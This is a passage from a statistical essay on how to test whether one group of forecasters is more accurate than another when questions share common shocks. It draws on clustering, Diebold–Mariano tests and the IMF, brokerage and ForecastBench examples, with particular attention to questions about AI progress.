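In simulations that MacKinnon and colleagues discuss, clusters that are too narrow generally produce many false positives, and the problem gets worse as the clusters grow. Clusters that are too broad make real differences harder to detect and also produce some false positives, especially when few clusters remain. One common rule is to choose the broadest feasible grouping, which MacKinnon and colleagues consider dangerous when it leaves only a few clusters. Another common rule, choosing the grouping with the largest standard error, is less likely to produce severe overconfidence but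 can be too cautious. In the example, the standard errors are 0.037, 0.058 and 0.080, so this rule selects the three drivers.

Questions can also be related in two ways at once, for example by topic and by closing month. Treating each combination as its own cluster would wrongly assume that mathematics questions closing in June are unrelated to those closing in July. Two-way clustering calculates one variance with topics as clusters and another with months as clusters, adds them, and subtracts the variance calculated with the combinations as clusters to avoid double counting. The subtraction occasionally makes the estimated variance negative, and the theory behind the method is less settled than for a single set of clusters.

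An analyst who chooses the clusters after seeing the scores can make the same gap look statistically significant or not. Suppose the analyst regroups the example's twenty questions into five new sets of four, placing each of the four questions that A lost in a different set. Four sets then have a mean gap of 0.1, and the fifth has 0.2. The t statistic rises from 2.06 to 6, and the p-value falls from 0.11 to 0.004. The analyst could easily invent a plausible label for each new set.

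Fixing the clusters in advance prevents this, and software can help define them. *Inference for Dependent Data with Learned Clusters* (Cao, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) forms clusters from a known measure of how dissimilar observations are, such as the distance between places, and provides a method for choosing how many to use. In its simulations, the resulting tests had false positive rates close to the intended ones. For forecasting questions, the measure could come from the wording. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) converted questions into numerical representations of their meaning and automatically sorted them into 12 topics to check their variety. The same sorting could define clusters before any question resolves.

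Similar wording is only a rough guide to shared shocks. A question about a mathematical proof and one about a coding agent may depend on the same model release. In the same work, a language model rated the similarity of pairs of questions within each topic on a scale from 1 to 4, and even the most uniform topics averaged below 2. The topics therefore contained few near-duplicates, but questions about different events can still share a shock.

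Analysts can use a statistical test to choose between narrow and broad clusters, but MacKinnon and colleagues warn that such a test will sometimes miss real correlation between the narrow clusters, leading the analyst to report standard errors that are too small. *A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (2021) recommends publishing its test beside the original results, whatever the outcome, instead of using it to pick the clusters.

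A newer approach groups questions by their scores and corrects for having done so. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (Akgün, Pirotte and colleagues, 2026), a revision of work from 2025, considers two forecasters who predict many series, such as exchange rates, over many periods. An algorithm groups the series by average score gap to find where each forecaster does better. Testing those groups with the same data is called double dipping. In the running example, an algorithm looking for two groups would put the sixteen questions that A won in one group and the four that B won in the other. The difference between the groups would look clear even if coin tosses had decided every answer.

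One solution is to calculate how large a difference to expect given that the algorithm has already separated the series by score. In simulations, tests without this correction produced far too many false positives, while the corrected tests stayed close to the intended rate. Another is to form the groups in one part of the period and test them in the rest. This detected real differences more often when the groups were stable, but only the corrected tests remained valid when relative accuracy changed partway through. Both approaches need repeated results for each series, but a question that resolves once provides only one score gap.

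### The tests used by ForecastBench

ForecastBench uses a paired bootstrap on the differences in overall score between the best forecaster and each of the others. This gave a p-value below 0.001 for the superforecasters' lead over the public in 2024. Karger and colleagues state that their tests assume independent questions, so the tests may overstate confidence if accuracy is correlated within topics or if most events are correlated. They are somewhat reassured that the questions come from many subjects and sources, which they think makes a meaningful change in their conclusions unlikely.

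Using diverse sources limits the effect of common shocks, although questions within a source can still be closely related. One template asks whether the average temperature at a French weather station will be higher on the resolution date than on the day forecasts are due. A heatwave could decide the answer for several stations at once. The 200 questions put to people came from nine sources, an average of about 22 per source. If questions within a source had an average correlation of 0.05 and the sources were independent, the design effect would be about 2, and a p-value of 0.001 would become roughly 0.02. The correlation would have to be nearly 0.09 to raise the p-value above 0.05, so the superforecasters' lead over the public is fairly robust to dependence within sources.

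A set made up only of AI questions lacks this protection. Science and technology accounted for 259 of the 6,402 valid questions in ForecastBench's bank, or 4%. Suppose that the same share of a 200-question set, 8 questions, is about AI, that the score gaps on those 8 have a correlation of 0.3, and that all other pairs are uncorrelated. The design effect is 1.08 and the effective sample size is 185, so assuming independence does little harm. If all 200 questions were about AI, with the same correlation, the effective sample size would be 3.3 and the assumption would be badly wrong.

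Questions that resolve from different sources may still be exposed to the same shock. Faster AI progress, for example, could affect a prediction market, a benchmark leaderboard and a company's accounts.

The July 2026 comparison with superforecasters produced much larger p-values. The Forecasting Research Institute reported one-sided bootstrap p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The null hypothesis was that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. As with Metaculus' spring 2026 result, accounting for correlation between questions would make the differences even less significant. A design effect of 4 would raise the p-value of 0.14 to about 0.29. Accounting for correlation would also weaken the case for parity, since a less precise test is more likely to miss a real difference.

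The superforecasters' score also rests on fewer questions than the size of the benchmark suggests. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench's public data, found that 57 of their 2024 forecasts on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms had resolved by August 2026. Those 57 carried as much weight in the overall score as 521 results from statistical databases. Even if all 578 results were independent and equally noisy, the average weighted this way would be only as precise as an equally weighted average of about 206 results.

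Dominus also tested whether superforecasters had beaten the market prices on those 57 questions, using a bootstrap that resampled questions individually. The superforecasters' Brier score was better by 0.0173, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. If the score gaps on different questions had an average correlation of only about 0.004, that interval would include zero.

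## Diebold–Mariano tests and why they need more than one period

A common shock can affect every cluster of questions in a year, but different years bring different shocks. With several years of results, an analyst can measure how much the mean score gap varies from year to year instead of guessing the correlation between questions. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995) proposed the standard econometric test for this, designed for two forecasters who predict the same thing period after period, such as next quarter's inflation.

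### The 1995 test

For each period t, the analyst calculates the score gap dₜ. The test statistic is the mean of the T gaps, d̄, divided by its standard error:

DM = √T × d̄ / ω̂

Here ω̂² is an estimate of the long-run variance,

ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

where γ₀ is the variance of the gaps and γⱼ is the covariance between gaps j periods apart. The covariances allow for serial correlation, the tendency of one period's gap to resemble those of nearby periods. If the forecasters are equally accurate in expectation and the serial correlation fades over time, DM approaches a standard normal distribution as T grows. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction is then significant at the 5% level. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the test as essentially a robust t statistic.

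The Diebold–Mariano test works with almost any score, and the forecast errors can be biased, far from normal, and correlated both over time and between forecasters in the same period. The original test has one outcome per period, so the correlation it allows within a period is between two forecasters' errors on that outcome. This doesn't justify treating twenty related questions from one year as twenty periods.

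With few periods, the test rejects too often. In 1997 Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed two corrections, which Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, set out. For forecasts made h periods ahead, the analyst multiplies DM by

√[ (T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T ]

and compares the result with a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. When h is 1 and the analyst leaves out serial correlation, the corrected test is exactly the ordinary t test on the period gaps.

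Suppose the year in the running example was the first of five. Groups A and B answer twenty new questions each year, with A always at 60% and B at 40%.

| Year | Yes answers | Mean score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 of 20 | +0.12 |
| 2 | 8 of 20 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 13 of 20 | +0.06 |
| 4 | 6 of 20 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 12 of 20 | +0.04 |

The five gaps have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so the standard error is 0.08/√5, or 0.036, and the t statistic is 0.56. With four degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.61 and the 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.12. Group A's lead in the first year had a naive p-value of 0.004, but it now looks like ordinary variation between years.

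A test that treated all 100 questions as independent would give a standard error of 0.020. The variance of the mean gap is therefore about 3.2 times what independence implies, so each year's twenty questions carry about as much information as six independent ones. Five years give only a rough estimate of that ratio, but the t test allows for this by using a threshold of 2.78 instead of 1.96.

The test also has little chance of detecting a real difference of moderate size. If A's true advantage were 0.05 a year and the yearly standard deviation stayed at 0.08, five years would produce a significant result only about one time in five. Detecting the advantage four times in five (80% power) would take about (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08/0.05)², or 20 years. Asking more questions each year would help only somewhat, because most of the variation comes from the years themselves. Even with unlimited questions,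 the test would need about 15 years of data.

### What the test is for

Few groups of human forecasters have a record that long. Hansen and Timmermann observe that the test would have had limited success if researchers could use it only on judgmental forecasts, such as those from surveys, because so few exist. It became popular for comparing statistical models. A researcher can fit two models to data up to 1990, use them to "forecast" 1991, and repeat this for every later year, which produces a long series of gaps without waiting.

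In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) objects that the test was meant for comparing forecasts but is often misused to compare models. Diebold argues that simpler and more convincing methods exist for comparing models, using the full sample. By that account, a contest between two groups of AI forecasters is the kind of problem the test was designed for. But we can't get the additional years the test needs by asking people to forecast past ones, because they already know what happened.

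### Forecasts that overlap

Many AI questions look several years ahead, which makes the shortage of periods worse. Suppose both groups make three-year forecasts every January. The forecasts from January 2021 cover 2021 to 2023 and those from January 2022 cover 2022 to 2024, so a surprise in 2023 affects the 2021, 2022 and 2023 sets. If the gap in accuracy between the groups responds to the sum of three equally large and unrelated yearly surprises, consecutive gaps have a correlation of 2/3 and gaps two years apart have a correlation of 1/3. Only gaps three or more years apart are independent.

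In a long record, this overlap triples the variance of the mean, so thirty annual rounds provide as much information as ten independent ones. Five rounds take seven years to resolve and provide as much information as about two independent ones.

The errors of good h-period forecasts should be correlated for at most h − 1 periods, so Diebold and Mariano add up the estimated covariances to that lag, at full weight, and ignore the rest. The sum can be negative, and a negative variance has no square root. If the five yearly gaps in the running example had come from two-year forecasts, the estimates would be γ₀ = 0.00512 and γ₁ = −0.00288, and the long-run variance would be 0.00512 − 2 × 0.00288 = −0.00064.

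Harvey and colleagues simulated forecasts six periods ahead and found that the estimate was negative in about 20% of samples of 16 and over 40% of samples of 8. They also list published studies that used fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six or more. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and the result automatically significant, even for the trivial lead of 0.02 in the example.

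The Newey–West estimate avoids negative values by giving distant covariances less weight:

ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2 Σ [1 − j/(m + 1)] γ̂ⱼ, for j = 1 to m

where m is the largest lag included. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine-learning forecasts with those from the Phillips curve, a traditional model of inflation, uses this kind of estimate with m = h − 1 and then applies the 1997 correction. That study has just over 200 observations. The reduced weights have a cost, however. For the three-year forecasts above, they would multiply the variance by about 2.1 when the right factor is 3, so the standard error would be 16% too small even with an endless record.

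*ForeComp* (2026), which presents software for these tests, reports simulations with 75 observations and forecasts 12 periods ahead. A test meant to give 5% false positives gave 15.5% with full weights and 11.6% with Newey–West weights. Including more lags brought the rate close to 5% only when the test also used larger critical values, which allow for uncertainty in the variance estimate. Harvey and colleagues likewise found that Coroneo and Iacone's method, which adjusts the critical values, worked best in small samples.

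Rare shocks cause another problem, because a short record may not contain one. Suppose two groups are equally accurate in the long run, but B leads by 0.02 in ordinary years and A leads by 0.38 in the one year in twenty when AI progress jumps. A five-year record has a 77% chance of containing no such year, and if B's small lead is steady, it will then be statistically significant. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves a related result for forecasts that give a range, where the informative events are outcomes outside the range, called misses. When a record is likely to contain very few misses, every valid test has almost no power. The Diebold–Mariano test can still reject equal accuracy often, but those extra rejections are errors. In one simulation with 250 rounds, it favoured the narrower range in 12% of samples.

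### Averaging within each period

The five-year example has already used the extension that matters most for AI questions, in which many outcomes resolve in each period. Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, set out the procedure for panels, meaning data on many units, such as countries, over many periods:

1. Calculate the score gap for every unit in every period.
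2. Average the gaps within each period, which leaves one number per period.
3. Estimate the long-run variance of those averages, using Newey–West weights.
4. Divide the overall mean by its standard error, as in the 1995 test.

Step 2 deals with the common shock. Any correlation between questions in the same year has already affected that year's average, so the variation between averages includes it. The analyst doesn't need to assign clusters, estimate ρ or assume that the shock affects every question equally. But the sample size is now T, so five years give five observations whether each year has twenty questions or two thousand.

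The normal approximation in step 4 needs many periods. For shorter records, Qu and colleagues divide the timeline into K blocks, average the gaps in each, and apply the few-cluster t test described earlier, with K − 1 degrees of freedom. At the 5% level, this test works with as few as two blocks, provided the block averages are independent and roughly normal. But two blocks leave only one degree of freedom, so the t statistic must reach 12.7 in absolute value. This happens only if the same group leads in both blocks and its larger lead is at most 17% above the smaller.

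Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2024), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data*, the published version of the OECD and IMF study discussed earlier, reach nearly the same test from a model with common factors. The gap on unit i in period t is

gap = μᵢ + λᵢfₜ + εᵢₜ

where μᵢ is the lasting difference in accuracy on that unit, fₜ is a shock shared by all units, λᵢ is the gap's exposure to it, and εᵢₜ is the remainder. (The full model allows several shocks.) Averaging over more units makes the remainder vanish but leaves the average exposure times the shock, which only more periods can average out. Akgun and colleagues offer two ways to calculate the standard error. One estimates the factors explicitly. The other simply applies the Diebold–Mariano test to the period averages, and it remains valid even if the factor model is wrong.

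They also give a version for a small, fixed number of periods, which uses the t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom and assumes no serial correlation. The five-year example uses this test. With strong common shocks it requires normality, and in their simulations its false positive rate stayed close to 5% even when they gave half the units heavy-tailed errors. The shared shocks in those simulations were normal, though, and shocks from AI progress may not be.

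Averaging within periods loses some information when there is no common shock. In one such simulation, with ten units and 100 periods, a test using these averages detected a real difference 63.5% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a test designed for weak dependence.

All these tests check whether one forecaster is better on average. If A were better in every fast year and B were better by the same amount in every slow one, the expected gap could be zero, and a test of the average should find no difference. Akgun and colleagues note that the same cancellation affects Qu and colleagues' t test when the blocks are groups of units. If one forecaster is better for half the countries and the other is better for the rest, the t test on the group averages can miss both differences. A joint test of whether any group's average gap differs from zero can detect them.

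### How often the tests give false positives

Qu and colleagues simulated equally accurate forecasters under several kinds of dependence. The table shows how often three tests, each with an intended false-positive rate of 5%, wrongly reported a difference in accuracy. The ranges cover panels of 50 to 1,000 periods.

| Source of dependence | Test that ignores links between units | t test on groups of units | t test on blocks of time |
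|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shocks for each group | 32–74% | 3–6% | 4–6% |
| Group shocks and a global shock | 64–85% | 14–30% | 3–6% |
| Two shocks in all the score gaps | 45–81% | 53–83% | 4–7% |

Longer records barely improved the test in the second column because its standard error formula is wrong, and more data only make the estimate from that formula more precise.

The third column illustrates how badly topic clusters can fail when they share a shock. Grouping can then be as bad as ignoring dependence altogether, and using ten groups instead of five raised the false positive rate. Qu and colleagues can correct the group test by estimating the correlation between groups and removing it, but the estimate requires many periods.

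When forecast errors were highly persistent and the analyst cut 50 periods into ten short blocks of time, the false positive rate rose to 11% or 12%, because neighbouring blocks were no longer close to independent.

### The IMF and private forecasters, 1990–2019

Qu and colleagues applied these tests to one of the longest records available. They compared the IMF's forecasts of economic growth and inflation, published every spring and autumn, with those from Consensus Economics, a company that surveys private forecasters. The comparison covers up to 86 countries over three decades. In their tests, a positive t statistic means that the IMF was more accurate.

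| Forecast | Growth: t (p-value) | Inflation: t (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, made in spring | 0.98 (0.33) | 2.08 (0.04) |
| Next year, made in autumn | 0.49 (0.62) | 1.83 (0.07) |
| Current year, made in spring | 0.93 (0.35) | 3.66 (below 0.01) |
| Current year, made in autumn | 0.00 (1.00) | 2.79 (0.01) |

Thirty years of growth forecasts for 85 countries were not enough to show which forecaster was more accurate. The IMF became relatively more accurate at the peak of the financial crisis in 2008, so someone who studied only that year might have concluded that it was the better forecaster. The IMF is clearly more accurate for current-year inflation, mostly because of its forecasts for less developed economies, where it may have special expertise. The evidence that it is more accurate for next-year inflation is borderline. Treating each year as a separate block gave similar results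 throughout.

Another of their findings deserves less weight. They divided the years into three blocks (before, during and after the financial crisis) and compared the IMF's next-year growth forecasts with those of a simple statistical model. A sign-flip test gave p-values of zero, which they describe as very strong evidence for the IMF. But their formula gives zero whenever the same forecaster does better in all three blocks, which, as with three clusters, would happen 25% of the time by chance. For the spring forecasts, the test on all the years together gave a p-value of 0.15.

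### A marketplace with thousands of buyers

*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) shows how much the choice of observations can change a result. Islam and Mohammed work for Field Nation, an online marketplace where businesses hire technicians, and they compared 24 methods of forecasting the monthly value of completed work. The baseline was the company's own method, which takes last year's figure for the same month and adjusts it for recent momentum.

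The first forecasts were of the total for the whole market. The Diebold–Mariano test pooled 126 errors for each comparison, and none of the 18 alternatives was significantly better than the baseline. The next forecasts were for each of 1,887 buyers separately. The test then pooled 66,068 errors, and of the 24 methods compared with the baseline, 19 were significantly better, four were significantly worse, and one was not significantly different.

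The buyers share the same calendar months, so a single change in demand can affect thousands of errors at once. The small-sample correction deals with dependence over time but not across buyers. Islam and Mohammed checked for this by averaging the error differences within each month and rerunning the test on the 25 monthly averages. All nineteen methods remained significantly better than the baseline.

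That check undercuts part of their explanation. They attribute the difference in significance to how many errors the test pools, but 25 monthly averages were enough to produce the buyer-level result, while the test on 126 errors for the market total found no better method. Those 126 errors came from 22 overlapping six-month forecasts, which span at most 27 months, so the two comparisons had roughly the same number of independent periods. The forecasting problems differed, however. Buyers' ups and downs largely cancel in the total, which almost any method can predict. In a typical month the total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median buyer moves by 32%. The baseline came second out of 19 on the total and 23rd out of 25 on individual buyers, so its disadvantage on buyers seems to be real.

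Naive pooling gave the right answer here because the better methods won by wide margins month after month. Islam and Mohammed caution that the dependence could matter with thinner margins. Only the monthly averages show which case applies.

### Applying the formula to one year

With a single year, the mean yearly gap equals that year's gap, so the deviation from the mean is zero. The variance formula then divides zero by T − 1, which is also zero, so the gap of 0.12 has no standard error. The t distribution would also have no degrees of freedom.

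Software will compute a Diebold–Mariano statistic even if the analyst enters the twenty questions as though they were twenty periods. With h = 1, the corrected statistic is 3.27 and the p-value is 0.004, exactly as in the naive test, because the calculation is the same. The test therefore gives no more protection against a common shock than the naive test does.

Adding a Newey–West correction creates another problem, because the result depends on the order of the questions, and questions, unlike time periods, have no natural order. Suppose the analyst lists the example's questions by cluster, so that the four no answers fall in places 16, 18, 19 and 20. With three lags and no small-sample correction, the t statistic is 2.3. If the no answers instead fall in every fifth place, it is 5.5.

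Including the covariances between all pairs of questions at full weight does not fix this either. The estimated covariances use deviations from the year's own mean, and those deviations add up to zero. The full sum of variances and covariances is the square of that total, so the estimated variance is zero whatever the data.

If the twenty questions resolved at different times during the year, the analyst could calculate a gap for each month and set T to 12. This would help if each month had its own shocks. But if everyone forecast in January and a new training method arrived in February, that method could push the gaps in the same direction until December. The monthly gaps would then vary around a mean that already included the shock, just as the gaps on the twenty questions do.

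## What a single period can and cannot show about who forecasts better

The Diebold–Mariano test measures luck by comparing periods, so it can't assess a single year. Economists have developed an alternative for forecasters who predict many outcomes in the same period. Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020) use it in *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?* to look for event-specific skill, such as the ability to foresee the 2008 financial crisis. *Comparing Forecasting Performance in Cross-sections*, by the same economists, develops tests for a single pair of forecasters. The twenty AI questions in the running example form a small cross-section, which is a set of outcomes from one period.

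Qu and colleagues accept that a forecaster who does well on many outcomes in one period may have made just one good judgement, about a factor that influenced them all. But once a shock has happened, its size is fixed. The factor model divides each forecast error into a response to that shock and an idiosyncratic error. If the idiosyncratic errors are independent, their effects average out over many outcomes, so the mean score gap is approximately normal and a t test on one period is valid. The argument is sound, but the analyst still has to choose between two null hypotheses.

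### Two null hypotheses and one statistic

The unconditional null is that the groups have equal expected accuracy over all the shocks that might have occurred:

E[d̄] = 0

The conditional null is that they have equal expected accuracy given f, the shock that did occur:

E[d̄ | f] = 0

In the earlier illustration with fast and slow years, A's expected lead is 0.16 in a fast year and −0.16 in a slow one. The leads average to zero over the long run, so the unconditional null is true, but the conditional null is false every year.

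The tests of these two hypotheses use almost identical statistics. In its simplest form, each is the naive t statistic:

t = d̄ / (s/√n)

In the running example it is 3.27. An analyst could report this as evidence that A was more accurate given this year's shock, or for the broader claim that A is more accurate in general. Which claim it supports depends on an assumption about the groups' exposures.

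The narrow claim requires the idiosyncratic errors to be independent given the shock. The groups and the questions may respond to the shock differently. If the expected gap differs between questions, those differences add to the spread s and make the test somewhat too cautious. If the expected gap is the same for all questions within a cluster, the analyst can measure the spread within the example's five clusters, which reduces the standard error from 0.037 to 0.028 and raises the t statistic to 4.2.

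Independence given the shock is a strong assumption. If one model release settled all four benchmark questions, their results remain linked even after conditioning on the year being fast. The analyst can condition on the release too, but this narrows the claim further. Conditioning on enough events would fix every answer, and A's lead would then describe only what happened in that period.

The broad claim requires the groups to have equal exposures. Under the factor model, the expected gap in squared error given the shock is

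E[gap | f] = (λ_B² − λ_A²)f² + σ_B² − σ_A²

where λ is a group's exposure and σ² is its average squared idiosyncratic error. With equal exposures, the term containing the shock disappears and the expected gap is σ_B² − σ_A² every year. Evidence about one year is then evidence about the others.

When two groups' forecasts are unequally exposed to a shock, a decisive result in one period can favour the group that is worse in the long run. In an earlier example, A's forecasts picked up 40% of the shock f and B's picked up none, but B was better at the details, so A's expected lead was 0.64f² − 16. In a year with a 10-point shock, A leads by 48, and a t test with enough questions will detect that lead. But if shocks average zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, f² averages 16 and B leads by 5.8 in the long run.

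In the running example, neither group changed its forecasts during the year, so the shock had the same effect on both groups' errors, and their exposures are equal in the usual sense. But if half of all questions resolve yes in the long run, A's forecasts are too high by 0.1 on average and B's are too low by 0.1. A constant bias works like exposure to a factor that has the same value every year, so the equal-exposure condition has to cover it too. The groups fail that condition, so the t statistic of 3.27 can support only the narrow claim.

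### Squared bias and idiosyncratic variance

*Comparing Forecasting Performance in Cross-sections* also divides the score gap into a part that comes from the shock and a part that comes from idiosyncratic errors. For each group, given the shock,

expected squared error = (exposure × shock)² + idiosyncratic variance

The first term is the squared bias. A shock pushes many errors in the same direction, so forecasts can be biased in one period even if they are unbiased over many periods.

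Estimating each outcome's exposure separately takes a long record, but one period is enough for a cluster estimate if outcomes within the cluster have the same exposure. The idiosyncratic errors mostly cancel in the cluster's mean error, so the mean estimates exposure × shock. The spread of the errors around that mean estimates the idiosyncratic variance.

For example, suppose two groups forecast the scores on four benchmarks in one cluster, and progress is faster than either expected. The errors in the table are outcome minus forecast, in points.

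| Group | Errors | Mean error | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 12, 9, 11 | 10 | 100 | 2.5 | 102.5 |
| B | 4, 12, 2, 14 | 8 | 64 | 26 | 90 |

B wins by 12.5 because its forecasts were 2 points higher on average, which gives it an advantage of 36 in squared bias. A judged the differences between the benchmarks much better, which gives it an advantage of 23.5 in variance. If the shock had been 9 points smaller, the mean errors would have been 1 and −1, the squared biases would have been equal, and A would have won by 23.5.

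These estimates are rough because there are only four outcomes. Averaging them leaves some idiosyncratic error in the mean, which inflates the squared bias by about a quarter of the idiosyncratic variance, or roughly 9 for B and 1 for A.

The same division works for probabilities. In the running example, 80% of the questions resolved yes, so A's mean error is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and B's is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The squared biases are 0.04 and 0.16. Adding the variance of the outcomes, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, to each gives the Brier scores of 0.20 and 0.32. A's lead comes entirely from its smaller squared bias. Doing the calculation cluster by cluster doesn't change this, because each group gave every question the same probability. Neither group tried to judge which questions were more likely to resolve yes, so the results contain no evidence about which group is better at this.

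Subtracting A's mean error from B's cancels the outcomes and leaves the difference between their average forecasts, here 60% minus 40%. If two groups have the same average forecast within a cluster, a shock that moves all the cluster's outcomes equally can't change their relative squared bias. Any lead must then come from how well they distinguished between the questions.

### Earnings forecasts from six brokerage firms

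Qu, Timmermann and Zhu's cross-section paper applies its methods to company earnings forecasts by analysts at six brokerage firms. If one brokerage does better in a single period, splitting the average squared error into squared bias and idiosyncratic variance can help explain why. Lower idiosyncratic variance suggests that its analysts knew more about individual companies, an advantage that could plausibly recur after a different shock. If the lead comes from smaller squared bias, it may reverse when the shock reverses.

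AI questions may behave differently, even if the errors in the underlying quantities are no more correlated. Squaring an error removes its sign, which weakens the effect of a common shock on forecasts that are not consistently too high or too low. Suppose that errors for different companies are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.1. Their squares then have a correlation of 0.1², or 0.01, and a brokerage's average squared error over 200 companies is about as precise as an average over 67 companies with independent errors.

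When one group always gives the higher probability, the direction of the shock affects which group scores better. By the arcsine formula given earlier, a correlation of 0.1 between surprises becomes 0.064 between the answers to yes/no questions with even odds. The gaps between the groups' scores have the same correlation in this case, so 200 questions provide about as much information as 15 independent ones.

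Surprises about AI may also be more strongly correlated than surprises about company earnings, because many benchmark questions depend on the same few models, while companies sell different products to different customers.

Organisers tend to ask about AI because they expect large changes and disagree about how fast. Much of the difference between two groups' scores may therefore come from squared bias, as all of it does in the running example.

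### The case for judging the year that happened

Supporters of the conditional test can argue that people want to know about the year that occurred. An organiser who has promised a prize for the most accurate forecasts of 2026 doesn't need to know how the entrants would have done in some other 2026. Adding questions also makes the answer to the conditional question more precise. *Nonparametric Regression with Common Shocks* gives the corresponding result for regression, in which estimates from a cross-section approach the expected value given the shocks that occurred, even if those shocks affect different units in very different ways.

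Conditional results can also contain information that a long-run average hides. In *Comparing Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan propose a way to compare forecasting models whose relative accuracy depends on economic conditions. If one model is better in recessions and the other in expansions, a forecaster who knows which is under way should use that knowledge. Qu and colleagues give a reason to expect such patterns. In some theories of investment, fund managers have more reason to acquire information about the whole market in a recession, because it is more valuable then. A test that averages over all periods could miss a skill that people use only in some of them.

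Someone planning for several more years of fast AI progress might therefore reasonably prefer the group that did best in a fast year. But a lead like A's may not last, because question writers will set next year's thresholds with this year's progress in mind, and both groups will have seen the same results. If B raises its forecasts to match A's, A loses its advantage even if progress stays fast.

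### The case for generalising over shocks

The opposing argument is that skill means more than having been right once. People who are told that A forecasts better than B will expect A to do better on future questions, which will involve different shocks. A result that holds only given one year's shock can't support that expectation.

*Cross-Section Regression with Common Shocks* (Andrews, 2005) proves that the t statistic keeps its usual distribution under common shocks in some regressions, but in others grows without limit as the cross-section grows, even though the null hypothesis is true. In the forecasting example of fast and slow years, which is of the second kind, the t statistic is typically about 6 with twenty questions and about 60 with 2,000. It favours A in fast years and B in slow ones, although the groups are equally accurate over both kinds of year combined.

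Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco (2016), in *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks*, explain the underlying problem with an example about investment. Households split their income between a safe asset and a risky one, whose return is the sum of a common shock and a part specific to each household. They choose the split after considering all the shocks that might occur. An economist then tries to infer their risk aversion from one period's data. With enough households, the average return in the data approaches that period's shock instead of the shock's long-run mean, and the spread of returns across households doesn't include the shock's variance.

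Suppose the risky asset returns 4 percentage points more than the safe one on average, the common and household-specific parts of the return each have a variance of 0.02, and households put half their income in each asset. Their true risk aversion is then 2. Estimates from single periods would average 4, no matter how many households were observed. The estimate would be about 18 when the common shock was one standard deviation above its mean and about −10 when it was one below. The negative estimate would wrongly imply that households enjoy risk.

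One year of forecasting results has the same two defects, because the mean gap includes the shock and the spread of the gaps doesn't reflect it. Hahn and colleagues recommend combining a cross-section with a long record of the common variable. In the running example, the long-run mean gap is 0.4 times the average share of yes answers, minus 0.2. If a long history of AI progress could establish that average, we could estimate the long-run gap without a long history of the two groups. But the history of AI progress is short, and past surprises may be a poor guide to future ones.

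An older debate among economists concerned the opposite mistake, treating shared bad luck as incompetence. In *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, Keane and Runkle (1990) examined professional forecasters and did not reject the hypothesis that their forecasts were rational, although most previous studies had rejected it. One of the four reasons they give for the difference is that their method allows different forecasters' errors to be correlated. If inflation surprises everyone in the same quarter, a hundred forecasts that were too low may be no stronger evidence of irrationality than one.

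Suppose one shock settles all twenty questions in the running example and is equally likely to make every answer yes or every answer no. Each group then wins all twenty questions half the time without any skill. Each has a long-run average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. In a year when every answer is yes, the conditional claim is true but means little more than that A gave higher probabilities to events that happened. Every possible year is equally lopsided, so the correct two-sided p-value for the unconditional test is 1, which is no evidence of a difference in skill.

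The conditional test is therefore good enough for awarding a prize, but not for deciding whose judgement to trust about later events. That decision requires either several shocks or a good reason to think that the groups have the same exposures and lean.

### Betting everything on one scenario

As in the hidden-coin example, a forecaster can win a contest by betting on one outcome of a common shock. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who structured the answers to "maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each one as accurate as possible. The winner also considered how many rivals were likely to make similar predictions. An unusual bet is attractive in a contest because, if it succeeds, fewer rivals share the top places.

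Suppose ten forecasters answer twenty questions that will either all resolve yes or all resolve no, with equal probability, depending on a single shock. Eight give the correct probability of 50% for every question, one says 95% and one says 5%. The eight get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. One of the other two scores 0.0025 and ranks first, while the other scores 0.9025. If the organiser hires the winner, and the winner keeps forecasting the same way, their long-run average will be about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 of the eight who said 50%.

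The best of many forecasters in a single period has probably benefited from luck as well as skill, which Paleka and colleagues describe as a winner's curse. They compare such a forecaster to a trading strategy that takes large risks, does very well in one period and later returns to the average. Adding more questions from the same period wouldn't necessarily help, because one event, like the COVID-19 pandemic, can affect nearly all of them.

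Selecting forecasters after the event makes this problem worse. The press often reports on people who predicted a crash, but it chooses them after the crash. Qu and colleagues examined a Bloomberg survey in which hundreds of forecasters predicted 14 American economic variables. Pairwise tests suggested that some individuals were more accurate than the simple average of their peers. After correcting for the number of comparisons, which exceeded a thousand in some tests, they found no meaningful evidence that anyone beat that average. Many individuals did beat a simple statistical model, so the forecasters had some skill.

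### What one year can still reveal

A single year is more informative about how well the groups distinguish between questions that share a driver. Once the driver's movement is known, an analyst can set aside its overall effect and look at how each group ranked those questions.

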